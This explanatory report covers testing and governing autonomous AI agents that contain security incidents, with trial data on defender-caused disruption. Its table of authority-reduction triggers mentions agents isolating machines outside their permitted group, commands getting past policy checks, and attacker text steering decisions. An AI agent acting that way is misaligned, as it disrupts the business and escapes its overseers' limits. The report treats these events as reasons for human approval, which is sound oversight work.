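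The article comes from Intezer, which sells an AI system for SOCs. The Hacker News (2026) had already published the same figures in May. The figures come from 25 million alerts that Intezer handled for its customers in 2025. Intezer scanned the memory of the running machine for 82,000 of those alerts and found active infections on about 2,600 machines.

About 1,300 of those infected machines, or 51%, had been labeled "mitigated". Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* gives the share as about 1.6% of all 82,000 scans. The 51% doesn't mean that half of all "mitigated" machines are still infected. To learn how often the label is wrong, a SOC would also need to know how many of the scanned machines had it.

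Intezer has an interest in the result, since it sells the deeper investigation that the figures seem to justify. It also used its own scans to decide which machines were infected. The sample may be unusual too, because Intezer's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026) describes the customers as some of the world's most targeted companies. The exact share may not apply elsewhere, but 1,300 cases are a good reason not to treat "mitigated" as proof that a machine is clean. If an agent had correctly isolated one of those machines, a test that trusted the label would have counted it as a wrongful containment.

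Analysts can also be wrong. In March 2023, attackers planted malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, a business phone company, which then distributed it as a signed update. Security products began flagging the app around 22 March, but some customers mistook these correct alerts for false positives. Security researchers made the attack public a week later. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

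A company that had scored its agent against its analysts' decisions that week might have recorded many containments as wrongful and told the agent to ignore the app. Staff should therefore review the labels again after a month or two. They should also scan a random sample of laptops, including some that raised no alert, because otherwise the test would miss any attack that had gone undetected.

Some cases will remain uncertain. If 288 of 300 isolated laptops were infected and staff can't tell whether the other 12 were, the share of wrongful containments is between 0% and 4%. The company should report that range instead of leaving out the 12. Staged attacks avoid the problem because staff know which laptops they attacked, though real attackers may behave differently.

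### Trials that count harm as well as attacks

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* is unusual in scoring both the harm from an attack and the disruption caused by the defender. The evaluation consisted of 134 two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Machines the attacker controlled added to the attack cost, and machines the defender disrupted added to the defence cost, according to importance ratings from an outside party.

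The table gives average costs with simulated office workers present. One attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, and the other explored more widely.

| Defender | Attack cost, direct attacker | Defence cost, direct attacker | Total, direct attacker | Total, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
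| AI agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| AI agent trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Every automated defender reduced attack damage, but they all did more harm than good against the direct attacker. Against the exploring attacker, only the agent trained with false alerts did better than doing nothing. These results depend on how each kind of harm is weighted, and attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for that agent to beat doing nothing against the direct attacker too.

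For several rounds, the attack software wasn't working properly, and the researchers thought the defenders were stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the defenders with doing nothing and got equally good results. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack.

Only five people took part in the trial. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator, so the results may not apply to agents built on language models. The researchers built the agents they tested, so the trial was independent of vendors but not of the agents' designers.

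Other recent tests leave out part of the picture:

- AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) ran a 14-stage attack against a Bitdefender product in detection-only mode, so the test couldn't measure harm from its responses.
- *SecRespond* (2026) grades 23 AI models on detection and planning. They reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to clean up completely.
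- *SIR-Bench* scores investigations. Amazon's own agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, but the benchmark doesn't put a cost on wrong actions.
- *OpenSec* counts wrong containments but, as noted above, doesn't penalise missed ones.
- Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, plan a test based on the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack that includes recommending containment. So far, it is only a design.

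None of these is a field trial that measures both attacks stopped and harm done in a working company. A company that runs the four stages carefully would produce this missing evidence.

### When to reduce authority at once

Some events should reduce the agent's authority immediately, without waiting for a scheduled review or for the grant to expire.

| Event | Immediate change |
|---|---|
| The agent isolates a machine outside its permitted group | A person approves every isolation |
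| Two wrongful isolations have the same cause | A person approves isolations for that type of alert |
| The inventory or the record of approved changes is unavailable | A person approves isolations that depend on it |
| The vendor changes the model before the company has tested it | The agent only observes |
| Text from an attacker has influenced a decision | A person approves every isolation |
| Staff can't release a laptop, or the log has gaps | The agent starts no new isolations |
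| The agent dismisses a real attack | The agent can no longer dismiss alerts, but it can still isolate laptops |

*SecODD* (2026) proposes similar triggers. It borrows a concept from self-driving cars, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. In its example, an agent isolates an important server after detecting mass file-renaming, but an approved data migration caused the renaming. The paper recommends reducing the agent's authority when information about planned changes is missing, and suspending it after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset. It also recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment.

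Software should make these changes automatically where it can detect the event that calls for them. Archer calls for every automatically created access rule to reverse itself when false positives spike. Attackers could set off this trigger on purpose, just as they could trip a circuit breaker, so the fallback playbook for isolating laptops should keep running while the agent has less authority.

How the agent regains authority should depend on why it lost it. If the inventory was offline for an hour, the agent can resume once the inventory is back and up to date. After a model change, the agent should repeat the replay and spend some time observing. If the agent isolated a machine outside its group, staff must first find out how the command got past the policy check.
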